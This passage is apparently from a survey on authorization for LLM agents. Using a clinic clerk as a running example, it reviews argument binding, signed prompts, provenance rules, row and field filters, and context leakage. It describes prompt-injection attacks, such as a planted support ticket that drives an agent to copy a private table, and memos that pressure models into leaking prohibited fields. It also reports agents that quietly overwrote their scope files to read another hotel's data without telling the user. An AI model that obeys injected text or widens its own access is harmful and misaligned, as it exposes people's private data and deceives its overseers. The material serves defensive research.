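|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 51.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 9.4% | 0% |

GPT-5 Reasoning's low figure overstates its resistance, because the model produced a valid call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and 8 of those 12 calls contained the attacker's arguments.

As with the scoped tokens in Hagverdiyev's experiment, a correctly implemented comparison should produce zeros. A clinic learns more from the loss of usefulness. On 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, the system lowered the utility score from 49.0% to 40.5% without an attack, and the number of tasks completed in full fell from five to four. The cryptography added little delay, since checking a complete set of signed steps typically took less than 1.2 milliseconds.

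The system also does not control what the model writes. One AgentDojo injection only had to make the agent mention a certain hotel, and it still succeeded with GPT-4o-mini because it needed no forbidden tool call.

Argument binding can stop the clinic's clerk only if someone else signs the steps. Weng and colleagues trust the staff member who holds the signing key and leave the link between keys and job roles to future work. If the clerk signs her own steps, she can include one that reads her neighbour's diagnosis, and the software will confirm that the call matches the signed step.

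The practice manager could instead sign a template, a fixed set of steps for sending reminders, and allow the clerk only to run it. The patients change every day, so the template would have to take the list of recipients from the appointment calendar. The clerk's note could then no longer change the tool, the fields or the recipients, but it could still change the wording of the messages unless the template fixed that too.

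### Signed prompts

Other designs sign the prompt itself. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) cryptographically signs a prompt's components so that the boundaries between them can be verified. A2AS includes authenticated prompts, which Neelou and colleagues compare to the signed requests that programs send to web services. A signature in A2AS can depend on a request's source, its content or the policy that applies to it.

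Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, also attach permissions. Each authenticated prompt contains its text, an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from and a policy, with a signature covering them all. When an agent turns one prompt into another, the new policy combines those of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation:

allowed = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

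denied = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

A resource must appear in all three allowed lists, and a single denial excludes it. Permissions can therefore shrink but never grow as one prompt leads to another.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in an evaluation covering six categories, with no false positives. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the system builds on the MACAW platform, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

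A signature alone does not stop the clerk. It proves that she wrote the note and that nobody altered it afterward, but she can sign a note asking for diagnoses, and the signature does not control what the model does with it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* identifies the same limitation in signed tools. An attacker can misuse a properly signed tool that deletes files, so the paper recommends combining signatures with limits on what each tool may do.

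In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the organisation's policy can set that limit. If the clinic's policy for reminders denies access to the diagnosis field, the denial applies to every prompt derived from the clerk's request, however she words it. The signature protects the policy from tampering. Signing may also help an investigation, because a clerk who signed with a key that only she holds will find it hard to deny writing the note.

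### Rules about where a value came from

Argument binding is awkward when nobody knows the right value in advance. A user may ask an agent to reply to Alice at the address in her latest email, so the address cannot be in a template written beforehand. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, address this by checking a value's provenance, meaning where it came from. Their system can accept values from three sources:

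- the user's own request and account identity
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email from Alice's verified address
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as a log of past orders

Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request and chooses a rule for each sensitive parameter, such as the recipient of a payment. The strictest source rule accepts only values from the request or the user's identity. Others also accept values from a named source or from the user's records. The router can also fix a parameter to one value, or leave it unrestricted if the user wants the agent to compose something.

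When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software checks that each value covered by a source rule appears whole in an accepted text. If the request mentions notevil.com, for example, evil.com does not match. Neither the router nor this check uses untrusted text to make its decision, so an outsider cannot get a value accepted by rewording the injection.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE with four models on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to change their plans as they go. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 37% to 62% of cases without a defence and in 0.2% to 0.3% with ROPE. When there was no attack, ROPE reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 36.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 65.0% to 45.0% for Qwen3-235B.

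In one failed task, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because an attacker could have written or altered the bill, and it could not distinguish the correct account number from a planted one in the same place.

Across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, 51 attacks still succeeded in the main tests. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user and involved no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value for the agent to find in untrusted text. Most of the 51 attacks therefore worked through free text, which ROPE's source rules do not cover.

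ROPE offers little protection against the clinic's clerk because it assumes that the user is honest. Under its strictest source rule, the accepted values are

{v : v appears whole in the request or the user's identity}

The clerk writes the request, so she can add any value to this set. If she asks the agent to send the list to her friend's telephone number, that number appears in the request and the check accepts it. ROPE also checks only calls that change something or send data out, so every read-only call passes. The agent could read the neighbour's diagnosis and show it to the clerk in its reply.

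She might also get the router to choose looser rules. Ma and colleagues describe a safeguard that discards any change that would make a rule looser than its default. When they tested it with four routers, no outsider's attack succeeded. But the safeguard would not stop the clerk from supplying her friend's number, because the default rule for recipients already accepts values from the request.

The clinic could adapt the idea by removing the clerk's text from the trusted sources. It could accept a recipient's number only if the number appears in the record of a patient due tomorrow, and have the database check reads separately. Even then, the clerk could get another number accepted by editing a record. Ma and colleagues require that attackers have no way to write to a trusted field, but front-desk staff routinely correct patients' telephone numbers. The clinic would need a second person to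 confirm such changes, or at least a delay before the assistant could use a new number.

### What a tight template costs

If the clinic closes every slot in the reminder template and fixes the wording, it no longer needs a language model. A mail-merge program could produce the same forty messages with no risk of misinterpreting instructions. Weng and colleagues accept that conventional workflow software is sufficient when all inputs are structured. They also exclude open-ended agents, such as free-form research assistants, from their system's scope.

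Their system is meant for work between these extremes, where a model interprets messy material but cannot take consequential actions by itself. In their medical example, an assistant analyses a patient's symptoms and drafts recommendations, but it cannot prescribe a drug or change a dose unless the action matches an instruction someone authorized beforehand.

Ma and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by replacing ROPE's router with fixed policies, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn:

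| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed default rules | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Any value in the environment is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| The router adapts the rules to the request | 36.7% | 0.3% |

The router almost avoids the trade-off, but only because it can use the user's request to decide which sources to accept. The clinic cannot use the clerk's words this way without letting her influence the rules meant to restrain her. It would have to use fixed rules for each purpose and accept that the assistant will refuse some legitimate requests.

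That is a small loss for reminders, which hardly vary, but a doctor writing a referral letter has to explain a patient's history in words that a fixed menu can't cover. The clinic would have to leave the referral template open and limit which records the application can place in the model input.

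## How a request can widen what the model reads

A database query determines which patients' data the model receives, whether the clinic's template is open or closed. The clerk can therefore reach her neighbour's diagnosis by making that query wider than the declared purpose, even if she declared the purpose truthfully and her grant is genuine.

### From a question to a query

In a simple system, a developer writes the query in advance and the clerk supplies at most a date. An assistant that answers varied questions needs a model to work out the query. In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) divides this work into steps in which the system determines what the question is about, matches any names to record identifiers, checks access, chooses the tables and the links between them, writes a query, runs it and summarises the result.

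The model can write the query itself, usually in SQL, or fill in the arguments of a tool a developer has built, such as one that takes a date and returns that day's appointments. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server lists each tool's name and the arguments it accepts. A model that writes SQL can request any table its account can read, whereas a tool's arguments limit the model to requests the developer anticipated.

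In both cases, software runs the call with a credential. At the clinic, this credential belongs to the service account. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the call's arguments come from the model and do not follow from the requester's identity. Verifying the clerk's login therefore does not verify the patient number in a call the model makes for her.

### An identifier in the request

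Baig and colleagues study hotels that share one database. In the usual design, a program names the hotel whose data it wants, and the server checks that the user has access to that hotel. This is safe with ordinary software, because the program's code determines which hotel it names. A model's choice depends on text that an attacker may have written. If E(p) is the set of hotels that requester p may access, and Rows(t) is the data stored for hotel t, a manipulated request can reach

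Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

This covers every hotel on the requester's list, not only the one she is working on.

The clinic has the same problem if a tool accepts a patient number and checks it against the service account's access, since all 10,000 numbers pass. Checking it against the clerk's own access may not help much, because a front-desk clerk could need any patient's booking on some day of the year, so her neighbour's number might still pass. The tool has to check the number against the 40 patients in the grant.

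A request can also widen what the model reads by combining two identifiers that don't belong together. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* (2026) describes a case at Supabase, a company that provides databases to software developers. Each request to its AI assistant contained separate identifiers for an organisation and a project. The server used the organisation's settings to decide how much data the assistant could read, then gave the assistant tools that queried the project, without checking that the project belonged to that organisation. A user who belonged to two organisations could submit the identifier of the one with permissive settings alongside that of a project from the more restrictive one, and the assistant would send the project's data to OpenAI.

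The tools ran with the user's own token, so she could not read any rows that were otherwise closed to her. She could, however, override her organisation's refusal to share its data with an AI service. That refusal restricts how the data may be used rather than who may read it. Anthropic found the flaw by having a model analyse the code and had not reproduced it on a running system when it wrote the report. It recommended that the server look up the organisation from the project instead of relying on the request. Supabase released a patch on 9 August 2026.

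### Filters, searches and joins

A query can also be too wide because nobody restricted it. If each tool has to add its own filter, a system with n tools and m tables has up to n × m places where a developer can forget one, so a clinic with 10 tools and 8 tables would have up to 80. A query with a missing filter returns extra rows without raising an error.

Even a filter that is present can fail. Suppose the program adds the grant's condition G in front of a condition supplied by the model, and the model's condition is "a OR b". SQL evaluates AND before OR, so it reads

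G AND a OR b

as "(G AND a) OR b" and returns every row that satisfies b, whether or not the grant covers it. Brackets around the model's condition prevent this. An empty scope is another trap. A program that adds a filter only when it has patients to list will return everyone when the list is empty. Baig and colleagues avoid both faults by putting the model's condition in brackets and by replacing an empty scope with a condition that is always false.

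Searches by meaning need their own access filter. The software converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. *Why LLM Authorization is Hard*, by Oso, a company that sells authorization software, points out that access rules apply to the original records while the search runs on the embeddings. A developer has to connect the rules to the embeddings, or a doctor's question about knee pain could retrieve passages from any patient's letters.

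Joins, which combine rows from several tables, can take a query out of scope even when it starts from records within scope. For example, a clinic booking might name a relative as the emergency contact, and that relative might also be a patient. A query that starts from tomorrow's bookings and follows the link would load the relative's record, even though she has no appointment.

Baig and colleagues measured how often this could happen in a working hotel database. About two fifths of the links between tables led from one hotel's data to another's at least once. The worst link did so in 15.72% of rows, because a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another. Every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Their system therefore applies the filter to every table in a query, not just the first.

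A join can also connect the wrong records. Ahmed gives the example of two tables whose identifier columns have the same name, although one holds account numbers and the other holds service numbers. The database accepts the join, and the result looks normal. At the clinic, matching patient number 4021 to appointment number 4021 could attach a stranger's diagnosis to one of tomorrow's patients.

### What agent frameworks check

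Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to connect models to tools, are an obvious place to catch such calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three restrict which tools a model can use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy that can block the call.

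LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and a key with limited powers, but within those limits it forwards any amount or customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may apply others that the audit did not cover.

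To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic ran LangChain with a simulated merchant and a fixed call that stood in for a manipulated model's output. LangChain executed the call, which changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, a control placed between the model and the tool, refused the same call.

ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on the operator's list, every restricted argument has an approved value, any amount is within a ceiling, and an action that must not repeat carries a unique key. Any error counts as a refusal. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even output produced beforehand, because a manipulated model could otherwise approve its own calls.

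The control refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and allowed all 10 ordinary calls. An attacking model was also given 40 tries and shown the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and the control refused them all. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. The value "not a number" passed this check because it is never greater than anything. The corrected rule requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

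The control's own designer ran these small tests, which involved payments and an outside attacker. The finding about the frameworks still applies to the clinic, because a framework that does not check a payout account will not check a patient number either. The clinic would have to supply a check that accepts only the day's 40 patient numbers.

### An account that could read everything

A well-known demonstration on Supabase shows how a database account with excessive access adds to the danger. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario, which the group General Analysis devised. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets, including one that an attacker filed as a customer and that contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows the instructions by reading a private table and copying its contents into the ticket,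 where the attacker can see them.

Supabase offers row-level security, in which the database adds a filter to every query. The agent's account was exempt from those filters. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that the agent bypassed row-level security, which it says stayed in force, but accepts that the connection had higher privileges. Both descriptions are correct because row-level security was working but did not cover the agent's account. Supabase also reported that no customer had suffered such a leak. It had tried adding warnings to query results and screening them with a model, which reduced the risk without eliminating it.

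The attacker here was an outsider who needed a way to get the data out. Willison notes that a read-only connection would have prevented this, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Read-only access does not hinder the clinic's clerk in the same way, because the assistant gives its answers to her.

### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues propose removing the identifier from the tool. Their threat model fits the hostile requester well. The attacker fully controls which tools the model calls and with what arguments, and may hold a valid account with limited access. The attacker can also send forged requests to the server and read everything that comes back, but cannot forge the identity provider's signature, obtain the database password or run code on the server.

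Their isolation rule is that no tool may accept an argument that selects a hotel. A tool for reservations takes a status, a starting date and a maximum number of results. The server learns which hotels to include from a signed token and adds them to the query below the level of the tool. Where a user has to pick one of several hotels, an earlier step offers only those she may access, and the server checks the choice again. For any sequence of calls σ, however the attacker chose it, the design aims to guarantee

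Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

This argument depends on four assumptions:

1. All data leaves the database through the path that applies the filter.
2. The identity provider's record of who may access what is correct.
3. Nobody can change the scope of a connection after the server sets it.
4. The server never reuses one person's connection for somebody else.

The third assumption does not hold for MySQL, the database in their deployment, because the application's account can reassign the variable that stores the scope. They present the guarantee as an argument supported by tests, not a machine-checked proof.

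The set on the right is also what a manipulated request can reach when the server correctly validates a hotel argument. Removing the argument therefore doesn't shrink the formal limit, but it protects against tools that omit the check and lets the system tie a session to one hotel, so the model can't name another. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers everything the credential permits, not only the task at hand. At the clinic, a token that listed every patient a clerk may ever need would leave her neighbour's records accessible. To prevent that, the token would have to list only the 40 patients in the grant.

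Researchers tested the effect of a tool's hotel argument in 373 trials across eight model configurations. The user could access three hotels but was working on one. In some trials, the request gave an ordinary business reason for also fetching another hotel's figures. When the tool accepted a hotel argument and validated it, models attempted the extra read in 26 of 41 of these trials, and the server returned the data all 26 times. The other 15 trials used GPT-5.6 models, which declined.

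The Claude configurations fetched the extra hotel's data in all 18 trials where the request gave a business reason, although they had refused all 26 blatant injected instructions under the same interface. The clinic's clerk would naturally give a business reason too, because a request to compare two patient lists sounds like work and doesn't resemble an injection.

In 56 trials with the business reason but without the hotel argument, the server accepted no call that named another hotel. However, the test kept each session's scope in an ordinary file, and some agents could run commands on the same machine. In 12 of the trials, the agent obtained the data by creating a new scope file (five trials) or overwriting the existing one (seven), and did not mention this to the user.

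The deployed system instead keeps the scope in a signed token, and its server rejected a token whose scope the researchers had widened without re-signing it. The 12 cases still matter for anyone who copies only the first half of the design, because removing an argument achieves little if the agent can edit the record that replaced it.

### Filtering rows and fields

The clinic's main defence is an enforcement point that takes the scope from the authenticated session and the grant, and treats every argument from the model as a claim to verify. For reminders, it would work as follows:

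1. The session identifies the clerk, and the enforcement point finds her grant.
2. The grant supplies the 40 patients, the 3 fields and the expiry time. They come from the appointment calendar and the clinic's policy, and nothing the model writes can change them.
3. The model proposes a call. If the call names a patient, date or field outside the grant, the enforcement point refuses it.
4. The enforcement point adds its own row filter to the query, so that a mistake in the previous step does not open the whole table.
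5. The query runs under an account that can read the tables only through this filter.

Because the clinic sets the limit in advance, the clerk's wording can narrow the result but cannot widen it beyond the rows in the grant.

The effect of each filter is easy to calculate for the clinic:

| Filter | Patients | Fields | Values exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 |
| Rows | 40 | 12 | 480 |
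| Rows and fields | 40 | 3 | 120 |

The clinic needs both filters. The row filter reduces the exposure by a factor of 250, and the field filter reduces it by a further factor of 4. These factors understate the value of the field filter, because the 480 values that the row filter alone would expose include 40 diagnoses, one of which is the neighbour's if she has an appointment tomorrow. The field filter alone would hide every diagnosis but expose 30,000 values, including every patient's telephone number.

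Oso says a model should ideally act with only the permissions that the model has, the user has and the task requires. It argues that only the application can compute this set, because OAuth scopes do not distinguish individual records. Oso concedes that identifying the task from a person's prompt is the hard part. Purpose-scoped authorization avoids that step by taking the task from the structured request.

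Baig and colleagues built two versions of the filter, one in the application and one in the database. In the application version, all tools must build their queries through one module, which always adds the filter, but a program that bypasses the module can read every row. In the database version, the application's account has no permission to read the underlying tables, so the same program receives an error. The researchers' production system uses the weaker application version because changing a live database required an approval they did not have. They tested the database version only on a local copy.

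Filters on long lists can also be slow. With 10 hotels in the scope, a query in the production version took about one second. With 15 hotels, it took ten seconds because the database switched to a different search method. The database version took about 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels. Baig and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a missing index but could not test the fix. A grant for 40 patients is also a list, so the clinic should measure query times before delays lead staff to ask for the filter to be switched off.

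### When only part of a request is allowed

The clerk may ask for something that her grant only partly covers, such as tomorrow's appointments along with each patient's unpaid bills. Ahmed lists three acceptable responses. The system can refuse the whole request, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow the question. Silently leaving out the bills is the worst choice, since the clerk might conclude that nobody owes anything.

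For reminders, it seems best to return the permitted part with an explanation. The clerk learns only that billing data is not available for this purpose, which is no secret. The explanation needs more care when the system leaves out rows, because a note that it left out one patient called Novak would confirm that Novak is a patient.

Other requests do not identify the records until the system interprets them. The clerk may type "Novak" when the clinic has three patients of that name. A helpful assistant would list all three and ask which one she meant, but that list would go beyond the grant. Ahmed's design applies the access policy before it shows any candidates. It accepts a single permitted match, asks the user to choose among several, and stops if there are none. The clinic would search for Novak only among the 40 patients, and give the same "no match" reply whether Novak was outside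 the grant or not a patient.

A request may also describe a group of patients without naming them, as in "Remind the patients who are seeing Dr Okafor". The decision point then cannot list the patients when it approves the request. Instead, it can issue a grant with a rule, such as "patients with an appointment tomorrow", which the enforcement point checks against the calendar when the query runs. The model's interpretation of the request can narrow this group but not enlarge it.

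Ahmed compared two systems on 21 invented questions with four user roles and two data sources. The first ran each query directly and violated the access policy 7 times. The second checked access, matched names within the permitted records and stopped when it lacked information. It never violated the policy, and 95% of its outcomes were correct, compared with 43% for the first system. Both systems received the same correct interpretation of each question, so the study does not show what happens when a requester misleads the interpreter. A filter taken from the grant would still work in that case, but a policy check that relied on the interpretation might not.

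### A malicious user with an agent

Most experiments on agents assume an honest user and a hostile outsider. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a malicious user could still exploit 44 known vulnerabilities in 12 families of web application by instructing an agent. The agent could reach each application only through a set of tools, which the researchers had designed from ordinary uses of the application without looking at the vulnerabilities.

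With one tool for each legitimate workflow, 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities (91%) remained exploitable. The other 4 could not be exploited because the tools lacked an operation or argument that the attack needed. The 40 include 14 of the 15 flaws in authorization and business rules, the group closest to request manipulation, where a request is valid in form but breaks a rule about ownership, role or the order of steps. The agent succeeded wherever a simple script using the same tools did.

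The choice of agent made little difference. Claude Code and Codex each carried out 40 of the attacks and Grok Build 38, and Grok Build's two failures came from badly formed or abandoned calls. No agent prevented a case by refusing. The design of the tools mattered far more, as tests with Claude Code showed:

| Tool design | Vulnerabilities still exploitable | Legitimate workflows supported |
|---|---|---|
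| One tool per documented operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| One tool per workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| One tool that accepts a question | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

In the last design, a model on the server matches each question to one of a fixed set of operations, fills in typed values and discards the remaining text. Much of its apparent safety comes from supporting fewer workflows. However, of the 17 vulnerabilities in workflows that all three designs supported, 9 were exploitable in this design, compared with 16 and 15 in the others. Tight limits on arguments therefore prevented some attacks without removing the workflows, but more than half of the vulnerabilities remained exploitable, so the limits are a poor defense to rely on.

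Yang and colleagues selected the vulnerabilities and built the tools, so the 91% figure is not an estimate for commercial services. They also counted an attack as successful if any of its attempts worked. The flaws were in the applications before anyone added an agent, and the experiment shows that the agent rarely stopped attackers from exploiting them. They conclude that the application must check, on every request, whether the user may act on that object. Even if a user may use a tool for retrieving orders, the application must still check whose orders that user may retrieve.

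### Requests that add up

One of the 40 successful attacks depended on a sequence of calls. A flaw in a practice shop let customers obtain a refund without returning the item. The attacker asked only for the last step, but the agent first looked up the order and opened a return, and the refund went through. When the researchers replayed the last step alone, it produced no refund. Each call was ordinary, so a check on individual tools would have flagged none of them.

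Reads can accumulate in the same way. Suppose the clinic lets the clerk choose the date for reminders and checks only that each request covers a single day. Every request returns at most 120 values. If she works through a year of 250 working days, and no patient has two appointments, she collects

250 × 40 × 3 = 30,000 values

That is what the field filter alone would have allowed, so the row filter has stopped protecting anyone. The clinic can prevent this by taking the date from its own clock. If staff sometimes need another date, the enforcement point can keep a running total. Let V_i be the set of patients that request i reads. The enforcement point allows the k-th request of the day only if

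|V_1 ∪ V_2 ∪ … ∪ V_k| ≤ 40

Each patient counts once in the union, so the clerk can repeat a job that failed halfway without counting the same patients twice. The total has to carry over across the clerk's sessions and grants, or she could reset it by logging in again.

The allowance also has to be tied to the right person. In the hotel experiment, some agents used a session file from a different trial, and the server's log attributed their reads to the file's owner. A clerk who borrowed a colleague's session would likewise use up the colleague's allowance and leave the colleague's name in the log.

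A user can also combine data from separate purposes. Suppose the clerk covers the billing desk on Fridays, where the purpose "insurance query" lets her see names and treatment codes. The reminder purpose lets her see names and telephone numbers. Neither purpose covers a list that pairs telephone numbers with treatment codes, but she can make one by matching the names. Starting a new model session for each grant stops the assistant from doing the matching with data it has already loaded, but the clerk can still do it on paper.

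Totals and counts can also reveal a field that the query does not return. If the clerk asks how many of tomorrow's 40 patients have diabetes, and then asks the same about the 39 who are not her neighbour, the difference between the two answers shows whether her neighbour has diabetes. As with the income condition in Byun and Li's design, the field filter has to cover the fields a query uses to select or count rows. Such a filter would refuse both questions, since reminders do not include the diagnosis field.

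## How a model discloses data it already holds

Row and field filters limit each new read to what the grant covers, but a model can disclose data it received earlier for another purpose. A doctor at the clinic might use the assistant in the morning to write a referral letter that includes the neighbour's diagnosis. If the clerk runs her reminders in the same session that afternoon, the diagnosis is still in the model's context, the text it can use when it writes. The database returns only the 120 values that reminders need, and every read check passes, but the clerk can still ask the model for the diagnosis and may well get it.

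### What builds up between purposes

Let R_i be the data that the application reads for request i, and K_n the data the model holds when it answers request n. If nothing clears the context,

K_n = R_1 ∪ R_2 ∪ … ∪ R_n

The read check limits each R_i to the set permitted for that request's purpose, but it does not limit the union of the R_i. The model can copy anything in K_n into an answer or a tool call. Chung and Badhe (2026) describe the same gap in assistants built into operating systems in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. Permission to read a calendar does not control whether the assistant later combines an entry with email, stores a conclusion drawn from it, or puts it in a message.

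Ending the session may not help, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry memory between sessions, as *PersistBench* (2026) notes. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the CIMemories benchmark tests how models use such memory by giving a model the remembered details of an invented person, then setting a task such as applying for a bank loan. Labels show which details are inappropriate for each task, such as medical history in a loan application. Frontier models shared inappropriate details at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

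### How a tool's fields invite disclosure

A model can disclose data in a tool call before anyone sees its answer. Many tools have a field such as "notes" or "context" that accepts any text, so a hotel booking can be valid and succeed even though the model has added the guest's home address to it. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a count by Shayesteh and Wilson, who found at least one loosely defined text field in 36.9% of 2,344 tool specifications from OpenAI's GPT ecosystem.

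Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether models would fill such fields with data that a policy required them to withhold. Each session included an invented profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. Their benchmark can mark a field as prohibited, optionally authorized, required or absent. In the main experiment, all four profile fields were marked prohibited for the tool and purpose in question.

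The model had to draft information for a product offer. The tool's arguments had places for all four details, and in most sessions an untrusted memo claimed that the offer needed them. Dong and colleagues count a violation when a value is in the context, the model puts it in an argument, and the policy does not allow that flow:

in context(value) AND in argument(value, field) AND NOT allow(source, value, purpose, destination, field)

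The same occupation might therefore be allowed in a call to customer support but prohibited in a call to a marketing service.

The test used six levels of pressure. The lowest had empty fields and no memo. Higher levels made the details a condition of the launch, then threatened an audit problem, and the highest claimed that a compliance manager had overridden the policy. The privacy instruction had four levels, from none to a rule that named the purpose and destination and took precedence over any memo. Each of five models ran once under each of the 24 combinations. For each model and privacy instruction, the table gives the number of sessions, out of six, in which the model copied at least one prohibited value.

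| Model | No rule | General rule | Named fields | Rule that outranks memos | All 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 (75.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 (20.8%) |

The models disclosed data in half of the 120 sessions, revealing an average of 3.25 of the four details in those sessions. The strictest rule stopped both DeepSeek models from disclosing data, but none of the Claude models. Haiku's low figure is partly an artefact, because the software could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and counted disclosures only in those. Its five disclosures would be 36% of those 14 responses.

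The two DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions. A search of their responses found no language about making an exception, so a monitor that looked for such language would have missed all 26.

Another test looked for cases where a model disclosed a person's income without copying the figure. The researchers set the income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000 and checked whether the model offered a different product tier. The tier stayed "standard" in all 60 calls where the policy prohibited using income. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, the two models tested followed the rule in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect.

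Synthetic profiles let researchers know exactly which values the model should withhold, which real logs rarely record. The experiment shows that these models can break an explicit policy while doing an ordinary task, but not how often deployed assistants do so, because it used one task, one tool design and one attempt per combination. The researchers also captured the proposed calls without sending them anywhere.

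The attacker in this study writes material that the model reads alongside its task, such as a checklist or a supplier's instructions, and may be someone other than the requester. The clinic's clerk could use the same tactic in her note by claiming that an audit requires the reason for each visit. If the diagnosis is already in the model's context, the database filter cannot stop the model from disclosing it in response to her claim.

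### What permitted data reveals

A model can also disclose a prohibited fact by releasing permitted ones. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* gives the example of a psychiatric medication, which can reveal a psychiatric diagnosis even if the policy withholds diagnoses. The clinic's three permitted fields can reveal a diagnosis in the same way. If the clinic reserves Thursday mornings for diabetes patients, a patient's name and appointment time reveal the diagnosis to anyone who knows the timetable. The clinic cannot remove the time without making the reminder useless.

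Facts from separate sessions can combine in the same way. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who asks an agent to note an appointment date and mentions the booking code in another session. Later, the agent receives a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Only the three sessions together reveal that the user is attending counselling there on that date. The agent might then mention it in an ordinary document such as a packing list.

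They built 288 invented cases of this kind and counted a disclosure when at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, place and date. The agent disclosed nothing when it had no history. It disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, and in 22.9% with the full history. The model in these runs was small and completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger models. Six other models, with up to 31 billion parameters, also disclosed the secret in some cases under every memory system.

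In a second test, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that linked records. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. A filter that checked only for the sensitive values would have treated the two versions alike, although the version with replaced identifiers led to much less disclosure.

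### Releasing only what a request needs

*Share No More Than the Request Requires* proposes to limit disclosure by relationship, purpose and need. A policy first decides whether someone with this relationship to the patient may receive each fact for this purpose. The system then looks for the smallest set S that is enough to answer the request:

minimise |S|, subject to

- allow(relationship, purpose, x) for every x in S
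- S is sufficient for the request

In the paper's example, a cardiologist wants to check a patient's drugs for dangerous interactions. The hospital's record contains ten linked facts. The policy removes a depression diagnosis, a therapy note and a bill, which leaves seven. The request requires two drugs, their doses, an allergy and a link to the patient's visit, so the system releases those six facts. It withholds the seventh, a heart-rhythm diagnosis that the cardiologist is allowed to see but did not explicitly request.

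Omitting the diagnosis could be a mistake. The diagnosis explains why the patient takes one of the drugs, and the paper concedes that a cardiologist might reasonably want it. An answer can meet the system's definition of sufficient and still leave out information needed for safe treatment.

The paper's remedy for inference has a similar drawback. Under an optional rule called inference closure, the system also withholds facts that would let someone infer a prohibited one with high confidence. It would withhold the psychiatric medication to protect the diagnosis, but a drug interaction check that omits one of the patient's drugs could miss an important interaction. It is probably better to let a treating doctor infer the diagnosis.

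A component called a planner, which may be a language model, turns the request into a list of needed facts. The paper does not resolve the case where a malicious request causes the planner to list more facts than are needed. The policy would still limit the damage, because it checks each fact independently of the planner. In the cardiologist's case, such a request could increase the number of facts released from six to seven, but not to ten. The paper presents a design without an implementation, so nobody has measured how well it works.

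### Checking each value for each destination

Another defence, Fu and Fu's ArguShield, checks the model's tool calls just before they run. For every value in a call, it checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool should receive it. It then applies fixed rules to send the value, hold it until the user confirms, or remove it. For example, the system can book a hotel room without sending the user's home address.

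The test used 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, half of them with stricter limits on disclosure. The results below are averages over four models.

| Protection | Unauthorized release, standard tasks | Unauthorized release, high-risk tasks | Task success, standard | Task success, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
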